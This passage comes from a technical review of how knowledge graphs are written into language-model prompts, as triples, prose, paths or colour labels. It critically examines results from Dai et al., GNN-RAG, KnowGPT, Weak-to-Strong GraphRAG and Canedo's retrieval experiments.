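where p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the two groups, A(p) is the accuracy at finding a single fact at position p, d is the distance between the groups, γ is a scaling constant and H captures the effect of distance. They estimated A from a separate task, checking whether an edge exists, and then chose H to account for what was left. On samples held back from the fitting, leaving H out gave a typical error of 22 to 27 percentage points, and including it brought the error down to between 14 and 17. Distance clearly matters here, but the formula still predicts poorly. One likely reason is that the prompts used to estimate A were about five times as long as those in the joint task.

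The penalty was smaller in a harder task that involved three nodes and step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3 70B lost 12% of its accuracy when the shared neighbours were far apart instead of close together. With the incident encoding, "far" meant more than 399 tokens, about a page of text. This encoding used about half as many tokens as the adjacency encoding in the shared-neighbour prompts (663 against 1,261), so it shortens these distances as well as grouping the neighbours.

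### Triples against fluent text

Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, found that rewriting triples as prose before putting them in a prompt made answers worse, even though language models learn mostly from ordinary prose.

Their first experiment used Wikidata questions from three benchmarks, with 2,000 each from LC-QuAD 2.0 and KQAPro and 64 from QALD-7. For each question, they took the answer path and added varying numbers of random neighbouring triples. They then gave the subgraph to ChatGPT and two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight model, in one of four formats: shuffled triples, chains of triples, sentences from fixed rules, or fluent text written by another model. The format affected scores more than the number of extra triples did. Shuffled triples did best overall, and scores tended to fall as the input came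 closer to fluent prose.

The chains, which the paper calls meta-paths, did worse than the same triples in random order. This is surprising, because a chain puts consecutive hops next to each other. But the method joined any triples that shared an entity, including the randomly added ones, so a chain could easily lead away from the answer. The result is evidence against linking every triple that can be linked, but it does not show whether a chain of only relevant triples would help.

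The fluent text might have lost because the model that wrote it left facts out or got them wrong. The second experiment avoids this by starting from text that people wrote. DocRED is a collection of Wikipedia passages, and ChemDisGene one of biomedical abstracts, and annotators had marked the triples each text expresses. The researchers generated questions from the triples, then gave the models either the original text or the shuffled triples. These are the percentages of exact matches:

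| Model and source | One hop: text / triples | Two hops: text / triples | Three hops: text / triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, DocRED | 55.25 / 73.38 | 14.25 / 19.88 | 14.00 / 18.25 |
| GPT-4, DocRED | 59.16 / 75.48 | 19.37 / 22.96 | 17.68 / 25.27 |
| ChatGPT, ChemDisGene | 43.47 / 57.54 | 7.05 / 9.80 | 5.70 / 7.57 |
| GPT-4, ChemDisGene | 46.69 / 60.89 | 10.52 / 14.66 | 8.06 / 19.71 |

The triples outperformed the passages in all 30 comparisons across five models, but the test heavily favours triples. Annotators had already extracted the facts from each passage, and every question came from those facts. A model given the passage had to find the facts itself among unrelated details. The experiment shows that extracted facts are easier to use than the passage they came from, which is a good reason to build a graph. The first experiment is more useful for deciding whether to turn an existing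 graph into sentences, despite the possible errors in its generated text. There is little reason to use a second model to write those sentences.

### What the attention measurements add

Dai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes the current one. They measured the share of the last prompt token's attention in the final layer that went to each mention of the answer. They could do this only for Vicuna, whose weights are open.

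On KQAPro questions, Vicuna 13B gave each mention 2.78% of its attention in fluent text and 4.69% in triples. Part of the difference could be because attention shares add up to 100% and the extra words in prose receive some of it. In a fairer test with both versions in the same prompt, the triples still received more attention (2.72% against 1.62%), although the gap was much smaller for Vicuna 7B (1.31% against 1.12%). These measurements are consistent with the accuracy results, but they don't show that attention caused them, because nobody altered the attention to see whether the answers changed.

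### Sorting the triples

Dai and colleagues also tried to improve on random order. They trained a small model to score each triple's relevance to the question, then sorted the triples by score, grouped them by relevance, or printed the score after each one. On the dataset it was built from, the scorer was 98.89% accurate at distinguishing answer-path triples from the rest. If it worked as well on the new questions, sorting should have put most of the useful triples at the top.

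The gains were modest and depended on the model. On the two large benchmarks, sorting raised Vicuna's results by 2 to 5 points and lowered ChatGPT's by 0.6 and 1.7. Printing the relevance scores raised ChatGPT's results by 1.9 points on LC-QuAD 2.0 and did not improve them on KQAPro, while it lowered Vicuna 7B's results by 6.7 and 2.7 points, respectively. If a scorer is that good at finding irrelevant triples, a developer could delete them instead, but the experiment didn't test this.

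### Damaged subgraphs and model size

In the last experiment, the researchers damaged the subgraphs by deleting between 10% and 90% of the nodes, or by replacing them with unrelated ones. They concluded that larger models are less robust, and even that robustness is inversely proportional to size. The evidence is that ChatGPT lost more points than either Vicuna model. But ChatGPT also started with a much higher score. The last column below divides each loss by the starting score:

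| Model and benchmark | Intact subgraph | 90% of nodes deleted | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 50.60 | 19.16 | 31.44 | 62% |
| Vicuna 13B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 42.98 | 18.48 | 24.50 | 57% |
| Vicuna 7B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 32.84 | 13.21 | 19.63 | 60% |
| ChatGPT, KQAPro | 54.03 | 19.91 | 34.12 | 63% |
| Vicuna 13B, KQAPro | 32.75 | 14.15 | 18.60 | 57% |
| Vicuna 7B, KQAPro | 27.63 | 10.49 | 17.14 | 62% |

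Measured this way, the models are nearly equal, and the larger Vicuna lost a smaller share than the smaller one. That is the only comparison within one model family, and it goes against the conclusion. On QALD-7, ChatGPT had the smallest proportional loss. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's size, and the model differs from Vicuna in many ways besides size. Results from three 2023 models can't support a general claim about scale.

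Calling this robustness is also a problem because a model that answered from memory would show no drop in score, while a large drop can mean that the model relied on the supplied facts, as it should. To tell reliance from fragility, the experiment would have needed each model's score with no subgraph at every level of damage, and a check on whether the remaining facts still supported the answer.

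The paper's other conclusion, that false facts do more harm than missing ones, also rests on small differences. On the two large benchmarks, replacing 90% of the nodes lowered scores by at most 1.5 points more than deleting them did, and for Vicuna 13B on KQAPro it lowered the score slightly less. Herbst and colleagues tested robustness to changes in syntax instead, and size did seem to help. Among models not specially trained on graphs, the score of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss varied less across four syntaxes than those of the smaller models.

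### Colour words for a node's position

All the encodings so far leave the model to work out the graph's structure. *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (Zangari, Baghershahi and Medya, 2026) computes part of that structure in advance and adds the result to the prompt as a colour word for each node. It uses a version of Weisfeiler-Lehman refinement, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. Every node starts with the label 1. In each round, a program pairs each node's label with the sorted list of its neighbours' labels. It then sorts all the distinct pairs in the graph, and each node's new label is its pair's position in that order.

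Here is the procedure on the running example, ignoring the names and directions of the relations:

| Node | First pair | Label after round 1 | Second pair | Label after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1, (1) | 1 | 1, (2) | 1 |
| Titanic | 1, (1) | 1 | 1, (3) | 2 |
| 1954 | 1, (1) | 1 | 1, (3) | 2 |
| Ontario | 1, (1, 1) | 2 | 2, (1, 3) | 3 |
| James Cameron | 1, (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3, (1, 1, 2) | 4 |

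The first round sorts the nodes by their number of neighbours. Canada, Titanic and 1954 have one each, so they share a label. The second round separates Canada from the other two, because its neighbour, Ontario, has fewer connections than theirs, James Cameron. A third round would not change the labels. The program then scales the labels from 0 to 1 and matches them to colours. With a palette of red, orange, yellow and green, Canada would be red, Titanic and 1954 orange, Ontario yellow and James Cameron green.

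The colours carry information from beyond a node's immediate neighbours, and similar colours stand for similar labels. But the procedure uses only the shape of the graph, so a film and a year get the same colour, and the colours would not help to find out where Cameron was born.

The results on algorithmic tasks are weaker than the paper's claim of "significant improvements" suggests. With GPT-4o on graphs of 10 to 30 nodes, the encoding with added colours and numeric labels detected cycles with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the better of two older encodings. On maximum flow (how much can pass through a network), it matched the better older encoding exactly, at 36.59%. On shortest paths, numeric labels alone did best, and on counting triangles, every new version did worse than the better older encoding.

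The gains were larger on Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, where the task is to identify a paper's topic. Accuracy was 49.0% without labels, 63.6% with numeric labels and 68.9% with colour words. Zangari and colleagues argue that colour words work because models have already learned how colours relate to one another. As evidence, they report scores of 15.2% when codes such as "Hue 3" replaced the colour words and 6.3% when people's names did.

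Those two scores are suspiciously low. Cora has seven topics, so random guessing would get about 14%, and adding a meaningless label shouldn't make the model less accurate than having no label. The codes and names probably confused the model in some other way. The numeric labels are the better comparison, and colour words beat them by about five points. Most of the gain came from computing the structure in advance.

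### Why structural tasks are more sensitive

The encoding matters most when the answer depends on many edges. To count a node's neighbours, a model has to find all of them, and the encoding determines whether they are on one line or spread across the prompt. The encoding matters less for looking up a single fact, because any reasonable encoding keeps the parts of a triple together, such as "James Cameron", "born in" and "Ontario". It also matters less for multi-hop questions. Each triple on the answer path begins with the name that ended the previous one, so the model can follow the path by matching names, without using the structure of the rest of the graph.

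The evidence on lookups fits this. Canedo found no measurable difference between syntaxes on multi-hop questions, and placing the triples of the answer path together instead of scattering them changed F1 by only 0.003 in prose prompts. Those prompts averaged 644 tokens, about as long as the incident-encoded prompts where Firooz and colleagues found that distance hurt performance. Canedo's models were newer, which may explain some of the difference, but the task was also easier because it required following a few linked facts instead of comparing two long lists.

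Some ordinary questions about a knowledge graph are structural too. Answering "How many films did James Cameron direct?" means counting his neighbours along one relation, and naming the films means listing those neighbours. Markowitz and colleagues found that JSON and YAML, which group facts by subject, did better than an edge list on counting questions of this kind. The edge list did better at finding the entity with the most connections, probably because that entity's name appears most often in the list.

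## Writing a graph as paths and clauses

To answer the question about Titanic, a model needs three of the four triples in a particular order. If the prompt lists the triples as separate facts, the model has to find that order itself. A path prompt supplies the order by writing the graph as chains of triples, in which each triple starts with the entity that ended the previous one.

A path is a sequence of triples (h₁, r₁, t₁), (h₂, r₂, t₂), …, (h_k, r_k, t_k) in which each tᵢ is the same entity as hᵢ₊₁. An unordered list, or bag, of triples can hold the same facts but does not show their order.

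A relation path, such as director → born in → located in, keeps the relations and leaves out the entities. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a path as an instance of a relation path. The same relation path fits thousands of films, so it works as a search plan. A model given only this plan would have to supply Cameron, Ontario and Canada from memory.

A meta-path usually names the entity types as well as the relations, as in film → director → person → born in → place → located in → country. Dai and colleagues used the term more loosely for chains of actual triples.

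Here is the answer path for the Titanic question as an arrow chain, as a sentence with one clause per hop, and as a logical rule:

```
Titanic → director → James Cameron → born in → Ontario → located in → Canada
```

```
The director of Titanic is James Cameron, whose birthplace is Ontario, which is in Canada.
```

```
directorBirthCountry(x, z) if director(x, y), bornIn(y, w), locatedIn(w, z)
```

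The arrow chain takes 76 characters and the edge list takes 96 for the same three triples, because the chain names James Cameron and Ontario once each instead of twice. The rule is a relation path in logical notation, so it contains no facts. It becomes a path only when someone replaces x with Titanic, y with James Cameron, w with Ontario and z with Canada.

### What "clause-based" means

The term "clause-based" has no settled meaning in this field. Logicians call the whole rule above a clause and each condition in it an atom, but in the sentence, each hop is its own clause. *CLAUSE* (2025) uses the word as the name of a system that controls which graph facts a model receives within a budget, so it doesn't settle the definition. A clause-based path prompt can be defined as one that gives each hop its own clause in a sentence or its own condition in logical notation.

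Several systems fit that definition without using the term. *Knowledge Graph-Enhanced Large Language Models via Path Selection* (2024) writes a two-triple path as one sentence, with a comma between the triples. A path starting from Titanic would read "Titanic director James Cameron, James Cameron born in Ontario." A small encoder then compares this sentence with the question to judge whether the path is useful. *Knowledge Graph Large Language Model (KG-LLM) for Link Prediction* (2024) also writes one statement per hop, as training data for predicting missing links. Arrow chains are common too, and Luo and colleagues put theirs between tags that mark the path's start and end.

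Free-form sentences can add claims that the graph doesn't contain. *KnowGPT* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its sentence format with three triples: Sergey Brin founded Google, Sundar Pichai is its chief executive, and Google is a high-tech company. The example sentence adds that Brin "has now passed the reigns to Sundar Pichai". None of the triples supports that, and Pichai actually took over from Larry Page. A fixed template can't add claims this way, but its sentences will be clumsier.

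### Shortest paths take shortcuts

The simplest way to find a path is to take the shortest one between an entity in the question and the answer. This takes little computation, and developers often do it to make training data, where they know the answer. But the shortest path may have nothing to do with the question. The crew shot part of Titanic in Nova Scotia, so a larger graph could contain (Titanic, filming location, Canada). That one-hop path reaches the right answer, is shorter than the three-hop path through the director's birthplace, and would even count as a grounded path.

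Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG*, give a similar example. For "Which countries border Spain?", a path can run from Spain to the euro to Portugal. Portugal is a correct answer, but a retriever trained on this path would learn to look up currencies when a question asks about borders. To prevent this, they give a language model the question, its answer and a pool of candidate paths, and have it pick out the relevant ones. They then train the retriever on those paths.

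When the system is in use, the answer is unknown, so a shortest-path method needs candidate answers from another source. Some methods don't need candidates. For example, Boeckling, Paulheim and Iana (2026) convert walks through the graph into text beforehand, then add the walks most similar to the question to the prompt.

### Scoring the answers before finding the paths

*GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2024) gets its candidates from a graph neural network (GNN), a model that gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of neighbouring nodes.

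1. A search that starts from the question's entities selects a subgraph of up to 2,000 entities.
2. The GNN updates every node's vector over several rounds, or layers.
3. It gives each node a probability of being an answer. The system keeps the most probable nodes, up to a combined probability of 0.95.
4. A standard graph library finds the shortest paths from the question's entities to these candidates.
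5. A program writes the paths as arrow chains and puts them in the prompt, and a language model answers.

The update for node v in layer l is

h_v(l) = ψ( h_v(l−1), Σ ω(q, r) × m_vv′(l) )

where the sum runs over v's neighbours v′, m is the message from each neighbour, and ψ combines the result with the node's previous vector. The weight ω(q, r) reflects how relevant relation r is to question q, so for the Titanic question a well-trained network should give "born in" a high weight and "birth year" a low one. Information travels one hop per layer. Canada is three hops from Titanic, so the network needs three layers to connect them.

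A three-layer network retrieved at least one correct answer for 88.5% of WebQSP's two-hop questions, using a median of 357 input tokens. A one-layer network reached 79.8% with 2,582 tokens. On one-hop questions, both did worse than RoG, an earlier system in which a fine-tuned language model proposes relation paths and a program follows them in the graph.

RoG also supplies paths as arrow chains, so Mavromatis and Karypis could change the retriever while keeping the same prompt format and answering model, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without graph facts, the model's F1 was 49.7 on WebQSP and 33.8 on CWQ. RoG's paths raised these scores to 70.8 and 56.2, and the GNN's paths to 71.3 and 59.4. Combining both sets of paths gave 73.5 and 60.4. Replacing the default GNN with either of two weaker ones lowered F1 on CWQ to about 50. Choosing different paths changed the score by up to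 ten points with the same prompt format.

The wording around the paths mattered less. An untuned Llama 2 had Hit scores of 62.9, 61.7 and 59.4 on CWQ with three versions of the instruction. The lowest score came from the version that told the model to make sure it used the supplied facts.

### Choosing paths and wording for each question

KnowGPT learns both which facts to extract and how to write them, using only API access to the answering model, GPT-3.5. It handles multiple-choice questions, so the candidate answers are available from the start. A small trained agent walks through the graph from an entity in the question and tries to reach an entity in one of the choices. It receives a reward of +1 if it arrives within a set number of steps and −1 if it doesn't. A second reward is higher when the path's vector is similar to the question's, and a third is 1 divided by the path's length.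 The three-hop path to Canada would get 1/3 on the third reward and the shortcut through the filming location would get 1, so the longer path needs a higher similarity reward to offset the gap.

As a fallback, the system can take the two-hop neighbourhood around the entities, trimmed to 200 nodes. It can write either set of facts as triples, as sentences or as a description centred on one entity, which makes six combinations. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option pays off, chooses among them. For each combination i, it computes

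score = c · αᵢ + βᵢ

where c is the question's vector, αᵢ holds weights learned from earlier right and wrong answers, and βᵢ is a bonus for combinations it has seldom tried on similar questions. It uses the combination with the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each combination separately. These are GPT-3.5's accuracies, in per cent, on two sets of commonsense and science questions and one of medical exam questions:

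| Facts supplied | Format | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.0 | 59.8 | 48.7 |
| Two-hop neighbourhood | Triples | 70.1 | 83.2 | 58.9 |
| Two-hop neighbourhood | Sentences | 73.9 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Two-hop neighbourhood | Description | 71.5 | 87.1 | 68.0 |
| Learned paths | Triples | 76.9 | 85.3 | 73.9 |
| Learned paths | Sentences | 80.0 | 88.9 | 75.5 |
| Learned paths | Description | 79.3 | 90.6 | 76.2 |
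| Bandit's choice | Varies | 81.8 | 92.4 | 78.1 |

The paper puts the difference between formats at 2.2 to 3.3 points, but the table shows larger differences. On MedQA, turning the neighbourhood's triples into sentences added 10.6 points. Extracting better facts helped even more there. With triples as the format, switching from the neighbourhood to the learned paths added 15.0 points. On OpenBookQA, the format mattered more than the extraction method. On each benchmark, letting the bandit choose the combination scored just under two points higher than the best fixed one.

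Sentences beat triples in all six comparisons, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found for prose. The tasks differ a good deal, since one involves picking the most plausible of four or five choices and the other involves producing an entity's name. The sentences may also contain more information than the triples did, as with Brin and Pichai.

In a further analysis of multi-hop questions from CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 82.98% with sentences and 74.47% with triples. On questions that need a wider view of the graph, such as what cats have in common with most mammals, accuracy was 78.95% with descriptions and 42.10% with triples. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes, but the percentages fit groups of 47 and 19 questions. If so, the multi-hop result was 39 correct answers with sentences and 35 with triples, a difference too small to support a rule about which format suits which question.

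### Rebuilding chains from retrieved triples

*Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* tests the path form most directly, because it rearranges triples that a retriever has already chosen. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the retriever supplies 500 triples per question. A program picks out those that contain an entity from the question, here (Titanic, director, James Cameron), and starts a chain from each. It then extends each chain with triples whose subject is the chain's last entity. James Cameron leads to both Ontario and 1954, so the chain splits in two, and the Ontario branch continues to Canada. The program also builds chains in the opposite direction, for questions whose entity comes at the end of a path.

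Next, it merges chains that have the same start and relations but different ends. In one example from the paper's prompt, a single line runs from Lou Seal, a baseball mascot, to the San Francisco Giants and then to three World Series titles.

Zou and colleagues compared the triples with the rearranged chains, using the same retriever for both. They tested on versions of CWQ and WebQSP that leave out questions whose answers are missing from the graph.

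| Model and benchmark | F1: triples / chains | Average output tokens: triples / chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CWQ | 61.80 / 65.95 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, CWQ, entity-based retriever | 55.75 / 61.12 | – |
| QwQ-32B, CWQ | 65.41 / 66.38 | 1,351 / 971 |
| QwQ-32B, WebQSP | 77.65 / 76.51 | 923 / 703 |
| QwQ-32B, GrailQA | 78.73 / 81.26 | 886 / 710 |
| DeepSeek-R1, CWQ | 66.78 / 67.60 | 1,027 / 838 |
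| DeepSeek-R1, WebQSP | 78.18 / 79.82 | 660 / 528 |

The chains gave GPT-4o-mini 4 to 5 more points. Training the retriever on the better-chosen paths added another 2.0 points with the standard retriever and 5.6 with the entity-based one. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, gained less from the chains, and QwQ-32B lost a point on WebQSP. But both used about a fifth to a quarter fewer tokens. Presumably they can link the triples without the chains but need more tokens to do it. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may gain even less accuracy.

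Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the path form. Rearranging the triples into chains leaves out any triple that connects to no question entity, which removes some irrelevant facts. When a question has two entities, the rearrangement also keeps only the endpoints their chains share, which works out part of the answer. The 4 to 5 points are therefore probably an upper estimate of what the order of the facts contributes for GPT-4o-mini on CWQ.

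Dai and colleagues found that chains made answers worse, but their chains included random triples. The chains here start from the question and use triples that a retriever has scored as relevant. Chains seem to help when they connect the question to useful information.

### How quickly paths multiply

A graph usually contains far more paths than triples. James Cameron directed, produced, wrote and co-edited Titanic, so a full graph has four links from the film to him. Adding links from Cameron to his birthplace, Ontario, and from Ontario to Canada makes six triples, which form four paths from the film to Canada. Written out in full, these paths contain twelve triples, because the two links from Cameron to Canada are repeated in each path.

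In general, if each of L hops offers m parallel links, there are

m × L triples, but m^L paths.

Arrow chains stop saving length once paths overlap much. With four links at each of three hops, 12 triples form 64 paths, and writing out every path takes 192 triples. With four hops, 16 triples form 256 paths.

Real questions can have far more candidate paths. When Zou and colleagues prepared their training data for GrailQA, they counted an average of 275 per question, and 98,602 for one question. Keeping one correct answer per question and merging paths with identical relations cut the average to 13.5 and the maximum to 137.

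The published algorithm also limits growth by extending only one chain from a given start to a given endpoint. If it reaches Cameron through the producer relation first, the only chain to Canada will begin "Titanic → producer". The director relation will still be in the prompt as a separate one-hop chain, but the model will have to connect the director to Canada itself.

Another approach is to rank the paths and discard the worst. Xiao and colleagues collect paths from two sources, a fine-tuned language model that proposes relation paths and a neural network that follows the graph's structure. Each path γ then gets a score for its relevance to question q:

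S(q, γ) = λ₁ × semantic similarity + λ₂ × structural similarity

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that add up to 1. They are equal for WebQSP, but for the harder CWQ questions the structural part gets 0.9. Paths that score below a threshold are dropped, and the rest go into the prompt, best first. On WebQSP, the language model's paths alone gave a Hits@1 of 84.8. Adding the structural paths raised it to 88.3, and ranking and filtering raised it to 90.0. Performance peaked at a threshold of 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.8, where the filter also removed useful paths.

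These paths raised GPT-4o-mini's Hits@1 on WebQSP from 67.1 to 91.1 without any tuning of the answering model. But the baseline received no facts at all, so most of the 24-point gain could come from the facts themselves. The paper's ablation removes one component at a time, which changes which paths the model receives, but every version still supplies paths, so it doesn't measure what writing the facts as paths adds.

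### Questions that don't fit one chain

According to Mavromatis and Karypis, 45% of CWQ questions are conjunctions, which put two or more conditions on the same answer. An example is "Which films did James Cameron make with Arnold Schwarzenegger?" A chain from Cameron leads to all his films and a chain from Schwarzenegger leads to all of his, but neither chain is enough to identify the answer. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* places the two chains next to each other and reduces both to the films they share: The Terminator, Terminator 2 and True Lies. The model then doesn't have to compare two long lists, but retrieval errors do more damage. If the retriever missed the triple linking Schwarzenegger to True Lies, the method would also delete the film from Cameron's chain, and the model couldn't tell that it had been there.

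A request for all of Cameron's films needs either a separate chain for each film or one chain that ends in a list. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) allows a set of entities at every step, which is compact but can lose information. The chain {Titanic, Avatar} → lead actor → {Leonardo DiCaprio, Sam Worthington} doesn't show who starred in which film. Long lists are also hard to complete. GNN-RAG's F1 on WebQSP was 74.1 for questions with five to nine correct answers and 56.3 for those with ten or more. On CWQ, the F1 scores for the same two groups were 61.5 and 50.1.

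Paths are a worse fit for counting questions. The answer to "How many films did James Cameron direct?" is a number that is normally not a node in the graph, so no path leads to it. The model has to count the paths to his films, and the count will be wrong if a filter drops one. Conditions on numbers cause a related problem. Zou and colleagues give the example of a question about rocket engines that burn liquid oxygen and have a chamber pressure below 79. A path from liquid oxygen to an engine shows the oxidiser but not the pressure, which is a separate fact attached to the engine. For such cases, their pool of training paths also includes the immediate neighbours of the question's entities and of the answers. Paths may be the wrong structure for some questions, and *PathRAG* (2025), a system for retrieving key paths, lists other substructures as future work.

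A chain also fails completely if one link is missing. Mavromatis and Karypis tried pruning irrelevant facts from the subgraph before running their system on CWQ. The GNN's F1 rose slightly, from 49.1 to 49.7, but the full system's F1 fell from 58.9 to 53.3. The pruning had disconnected some subgraphs, leaving no path from the question to the candidate answer and so no facts in the prompt. An unordered list of triples would still have given the model the remaining facts.

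## How models use a supplied graph without further training

Researchers study how a fixed model uses a supplied graph by changing the graph or the accompanying instruction and checking how this affects the answers.

### Graph or paragraph

In an early study, *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models treat a described graph as a graph. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B sort research papers in a citation network by subject. Each prompt contained a paper's text and the titles of its neighbours in the network.

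The first experiment removed the prompt's description of the graph, which explained which papers were one or two hops away. This left a plain list of titles, with subject labels in some versions. GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.8 points across five prompt styles, and it was higher with the plain list in four of them.

The second experiment kept the description but scrambled the links. Huang and colleagues reattached the two-hop neighbours to random one-hop neighbours, attached them all to a single one, or linked the one-hop neighbours in a path. They also tested graph neural networks on the scrambled graphs. Across three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 5.55 points for the networks and 0.25 for the language models. The researchers concluded that language models treat such a prompt as a paragraph with extra keywords. In line with this, removing neighbours that shared the subject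 of the paper being classified lowered accuracy, while removing neighbours from other subjects raised it.

That conclusion applies better to predicting a paper's subject than to question answering. A paper's neighbours are a clue to its subject whichever of them cite each other, so the structure added little. In a knowledge graph, the links are the facts, so changing James Cameron's birthplace to Queensland changes the answer but barely changes the keywords.

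Later results on similar tasks are mixed. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, found that unordered neighbour descriptions generally worked at least as well as structured ones, even after training. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) found that language models can also handle graphs whose linked nodes tend to differ, contrary to what earlier prompting results implied. Letting the model query the graph through code made it less brittle.

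### Six API models and 125 questions

Canedo ran a much more detailed test on knowledge graph questions, with 30,841 trials in 16 experiments. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three vendors have released stronger models since.

The 125 Wikidata questions came from two public benchmarks. The 82 from LC-QuAD 2.0 needed one or two hops, and the 43 from QALD-10 needed at least three. Each question came with a database query that produces its answer, and Canedo used the query to find the answer path. The standard subgraph had 50 triples, made up of the path and true facts about nearby entities.

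This means no retriever was involved, and a real one could fail in ways these subgraphs don't represent. The subgraphs also contained errors. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the software linked the question to the wrong Alexander and collected facts about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond.

The strict prompt instructed the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples it used. The permissive prompt invited it to combine the facts with its own knowledge. A third prompt supplied no facts and asked for an answer to the best of the model's knowledge. These are the average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

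| Facts in the prompt | Strict | Permissive | Best of your knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 | Not run |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 | Not run |
| None | 0.035 | Not run | 0.299 |

Within a column, only the facts change. Comparing across columns is riskier, since the prompts also differ.

### Losing the path and adding clutter

When given the subgraph for a different question, the models lost nearly all of their score under the strict prompt and almost two-thirds of it under the permissive one. The remaining score came from memory. Under the permissive prompt, F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they couldn't. If a company's retriever fails on a private graph, its score would probably be closer to the second figure. Average scores also differed widely between models, with GPT-5 at 0.387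 and Haiku 4.5 at 0.027.

Canedo then did the reverse on four of the six models, keeping the answer path and replacing a growing share of the other triples with triples from an unrelated question's subgraph. The prompt stayed at 50 triples. For the Titanic question, this would be like replacing Cameron's birth year with the location of a Korean university. Replacing all of the off-path triples changed F1 by +0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to +0.031. Memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the change was also close to zero (+0.015) on the 48 questions the models couldn't answer unaided.

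Evidence faithfulness fell from 0.914 to 0.888. Canedo attributes this to models citing irrelevant triples more often, but those triples were also in the prompt, so citing them should not lower the score.

The paper recommends working on retrieval recall (getting the answer path into the prompt) rather than precision (keeping other material out). The advice on recall is well supported, but the advice on precision depends on an unusual definition, which counts any triple from the question's own neighbourhood as relevant, even if it is useless for answering. The experiment therefore replaced useless triples from the neighbourhood with unrelated ones, which may be easier to ignore. A fact about a Korean university, for example, may distract a model less than the birthplace of Titanic's other producer. The answer path also took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so even the most cluttered prompts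 were nearly half useful, whereas real retrievers can return hundreds of triples for a path of three.

A test of subgraph size comes closer to measuring how much irrelevant triples lower F1. On the 77 questions shared by all three conditions, F1 was 0.752 with only the answer path, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. Those differences could be chance, although the data would also fit a loss of up to 0.075 from adding triples to reach 25. The scores on all questions (0.591, 0.737 and 0.649) aren't comparable, because the program skipped any question whose subgraph was too small for a given size. Each condition therefore had a different set of questions, and the 25-triple set was the easiest. In a separate experiment, going from 50 triples to 200 changed F1 by +0.007. These models can evidently find a path among a couple of hundred triples, so a developer risks more by dropping a triple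 on the path than by keeping some useless ones.

Other changes made little difference or lowered scores. The syntax and order of the triples had no measurable effect on multi-hop questions, and order still had no measurable effect with 200 triples. Telling the models to think step by step lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions of two to four hops. The models scored 0.520 when given only the correct triples for one hop at a time, along with the previous hop's answer, and 0.578 when given the whole subgraph at once. Canedo suggests that the models needed to see the whole problem, but early mistakes carried into later hops could also explain the lower score.

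### How a mismatched baseline made graphs look harmful

Canedo originally found that supplying a graph hurt performance on harder questions, but the paper retracts this finding. The original comparison gave the models a correct subgraph and the strict prompt, which told them to use only the supplied facts. Canedo left that instruction out of the baseline because it seemed pointless without any facts. In this comparison, the graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions.

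The two conditions differed in more than the graph. One allowed the models to answer from memory and the other didn't. With no facts at all, that difference in prompts was enough to move F1 from 0.299 to 0.035, and a reworded strict prompt brought it down to 0.019. When Canedo used the strict prompt in both conditions, the apparent harm disappeared:

| Strict prompt | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
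|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| No facts | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Difference | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |

The four-hop result covers only 12 questions and could be chance (p = 0.109).

A matched baseline correctly measures how much the facts contribute to a system with a given prompt. But the prompt in this one tells the model not to use its memory, which makes almost any graph look valuable. A developer deciding whether to build a graph needs to compare the best available system that has a graph with the best one that doesn't, and the two may well need different prompts.

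The closest match to that comparison in Canedo's data is between the permissive prompt with a correct subgraph and the free prompt with no facts. The graph raised F1 by 0.699 at one hop and 0.234 at two, made no clear difference at three, and lowered F1 from 0.545 to 0.425 at four. So the retraction doesn't establish that a graph never hurts. However, only four of the 12 four-hop subgraphs contained the full answer, which makes the four-hop result a poor test of whether a good subgraph helps.

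The decline in score from one hop to four also cannot be attributed to the number of hops, because all the one- and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and all those with more hops came from QALD-10. The QALD-10 questions had more correct answers each (7.70 on average, against 3.12), and only 16 of their 43 subgraphs contained all of the correct answers, compared with 76 of 82 for LC-QuAD 2.0. Any of these differences could lower the score.

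### What the graph adds to memory

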